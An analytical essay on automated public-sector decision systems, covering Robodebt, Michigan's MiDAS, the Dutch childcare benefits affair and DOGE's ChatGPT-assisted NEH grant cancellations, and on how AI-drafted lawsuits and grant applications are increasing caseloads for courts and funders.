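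Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, and the department wanted to keep its staff out of most of them. It left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to recipients so that they would have to respond online. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

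The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It hoped to recover most of that from people like Mia, whereas our AI caseworker saves money on wages. The department therefore had a reason to automate reviews it had never employed anyone to do.

### Why the department did it

The Royal Commission described a "powerful drive for savings", strongly expressed ministerial views on welfare, and intense pressure on public servants. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* adds that the scheme's managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. A pilot had indicated that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but nobody in charge acted on the finding.

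None of this required competition. On the three tests of shelter, the department was safe from closure, ministers and managers stood to gain from delegating, and the law prohibited what they did by requiring them to use actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and wrongly claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

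The rule took years to have any effect. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, records that tribunals had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by May 2017. The department corrected those people's debts but did not change how it handled everyone else's. It could have appealed, but a higher court might then have ruled against the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore.

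How much the officials knew is less certain. Murphy saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents, which the victims' lawyers used to claim that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled, so no court decided that claim at trial.

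The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Some people killed themselves after receiving a debt notice.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. The agency was under financial pressure and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan STPP, 2024). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the $47 million system often accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data.

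Robodebt mostly accused people of owing money, whereas MiDAS accused them of fraud, and Michigan then seized their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the accusations the state had rechecked were wrong. A fuller state review in 2017 found errors in roughly 85% of the 40,000 or so accusations the system had made alone, and in roughly 44% of the 22,600 or so in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but staff probably prevented many errors, although they also approved thousands of false accusations.

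Keeping people in charge of decisions doesn't guarantee fair treatment. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, people did much of the harm themselves. For years, the tax authority demanded back a family's entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Officials had chosen this all-or-nothing reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to flag risky applications. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked the flagged applications weren't told why they had been flagged.

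### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

All three systems used fixed rules or older kinds of model. Robodebt's central step was simple division, and a more capable AI couldn't have made it accurate, because a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But a current system could read payslips and write to employers, so it might make far fewer mistakes.

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to find grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture. DOGE staff gave it short project descriptions and asked whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, a staff member then copied ChatGPT's reasons into the spreadsheets used to choose which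 grants to cancel. The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

In May 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked the terminations. She found that they violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes her as writing that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor gives the government a free hand.

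DOGE's staff chose the question and kept the final say, so they mostly delegated the reading rather than the decision. But ChatGPT let a few outsiders go through 1,400 grants without the agency's usual reviewers, who might have objected. The Carnegie warning about leaders who use AI to get around human checks fits this case better than any theory about costs.

### How long it took to undo them

| | Time until it stopped or lost in court | What ended it | Repayment or compensation |
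|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years and 4 months | Lawsuits and advice from the Solicitor-General | Payments expected until July 2028 |
| Michigan | Almost 2 years of decisions without staff | The agency brought staff back in | Settlement approved in January 2023 |
| Netherlands | More than ten years | A change of mind by the highest administrative court | Still under way in 2025 |
| Humanities grants | 13 months | A federal court | Terminations declared void |

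The grant holders may have won sooner partly because three large scholarly associations sued on their behalf. Most people with a Robodebt had no such organisation acting for them, and many couldn't work out how the department had calculated the debt.

Reversal was also expensive. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which probably includes the refunds. Refunds only return money that the government should never have taken, so it seems fairer to leave them out. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives A$971 million in costs to government agencies. Adding the two settlements, of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million, gives

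971 + 112 + 548.5 = A$1,631.5 million

or nearly as much as the package was supposed to save. In Michigan, by contrast, the state settled for $20 million. AI Incident Database puts the number of eligible claimants at about 8,100, out of some 40,000 people whom the system had accused, so a state that cared only about money might not find this much of a deterrent.

Australia undid Robodebt by cancelling the debts and returning the money, so it didn't have to review 433,000 files. That wouldn't work if an AI system had decided disability benefit claims for four years. Somebody would have to decide those claims again, and the office might no longer employ anyone able to do so.

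Ending Robodebt didn't permanently return benefit decisions to people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review, published algorithms, and possibly a body to audit them. These are sensible proposals for better automation, but they don't reserve a share of benefit decisions for officials.

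Case reports also give a distorted picture of how often automation fails. If a hundred agencies automate and five cause a scandal, inquiries will describe those five and not the ones that ran without trouble. Refusals to automate are just as hard to find. If Australia's ministers had dropped income averaging when their lawyers objected, the only trace might be an internal memo. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how many sheltered agencies delegate, or how many would reverse a system that worked well but left people with nothing to decide.

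### When AI makes more work for the office

AI can put pressure on an office even if its budget stays the same and nobody compares it with a private firm. Suppose ten officers at a benefits office decide 1,000 appeals a month. Claimants then start using chatbots that write an appeal in five minutes, and the number of appeals rises to 1,500 a month. The office can hire five more officers, discourage appeals, or let an AI system decide some of them. If it does nothing, its backlog grows by 500 appeals a month.

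American federal courts have the clearest figures. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases not brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer filed 41,490 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the average before generative AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. These cases accounted for 59% of the growth in civil lawsuits.

They also create more work per case. Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* quotes the study's estimate that entries in the court record from such cases, counted over their first 180 days, rose by 158%. If the number of cases doubled, that is about

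2.58 / 2 = 1.29

times as many entries per case. The study hasn't yet gone through peer review.

Making complaints quicker to draft would bring in more cases, even if it doesn't help people win. Between 1998 and 2017, plaintiffs without a lawyer lost 96% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A 4% chance of winning $12,000 is worth $480 on average, or $75 after the $405 filing fee. Few people would spend three evenings writing a complaint for $75, but more might spend half an hour with a chatbot. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a software manager who, with his son, used AI to sue over the treatment of Asian American applicants. He has no legal training, speaks English as a second language, and calls AI "a game changer".

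### Did AI cause the rise?

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, offers a way to check. Across about 2.8 million federal filings, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards, and the increase survived adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. If the old share had continued, about a third of the recent cases would be missing:

(16.94 − 11.33) / 16.94 = 33%

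Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI writing in civil rights and some other statutory cases, where the rise was especially large. After subtracting false alarms, he found them in 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote themselves instead of filling in a standard form. The complaints with detectable AI writing would therefore explain less than half of the rise, even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI.

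This comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of cases, and AI detectors miss text that someone has rewritten. A person might also ask a chatbot whether she has a case, then write the complaint herself. But some of the people who used AI would have sued anyway. In Shah and Levy's sample of 1,600 complaints, AI text rose from almost none to more than 18% in 2026. The growth is concentrated in fairly formulaic cases, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, where chatbots should help most. AI therefore probably caused a good part of the increase, but these studies can't rule out other causes, such as rising legal fees.

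Research funders have seen similar jumps. Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,058 in 2025. AI makes proposals quicker to write, but the total alone doesn't show how much of the rise it caused, because the United States was also cutting research funding that year, which gave scientists another reason to apply in Europe.

In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, reported that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. It suspected that some researchers were using AI to produce applications. The agency limited each lead scientist to six applications a year and said it would not consider proposals substantially developed by AI.

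### Hire, ration or automate

The limit on applications is a form of rationing that lets scientists keep judging the proposals. A funder can do this because nobody has a right to apply for forty grants, but a court has to deal with every valid complaint and a benefits office with every valid appeal. Unless the legislature raises fees or narrows the right to appeal, courts and benefits offices can only hire people, let the queue grow or automate. The right to have one's case heard protects people against careless decisions, but it could therefore also increase the pressure to let AI decide cases.

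Court staff have already delegated some work to AI. In October 2025, two federal judges told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to prepare orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders after lawyers noticed the errors. They said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and they didn't blame a surge in filings, so these cases are better evidence of individual use than of courts delegating to keep up with workloads made by AI.

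In Shah and Levy's data, cases without a lawyer aren't ending any faster than before. If courts had responded to the extra filings by letting AI dispose of the simple ones, many of those cases would probably have ended sooner. For now, judges seem to be doing the extra work themselves or letting it wait.
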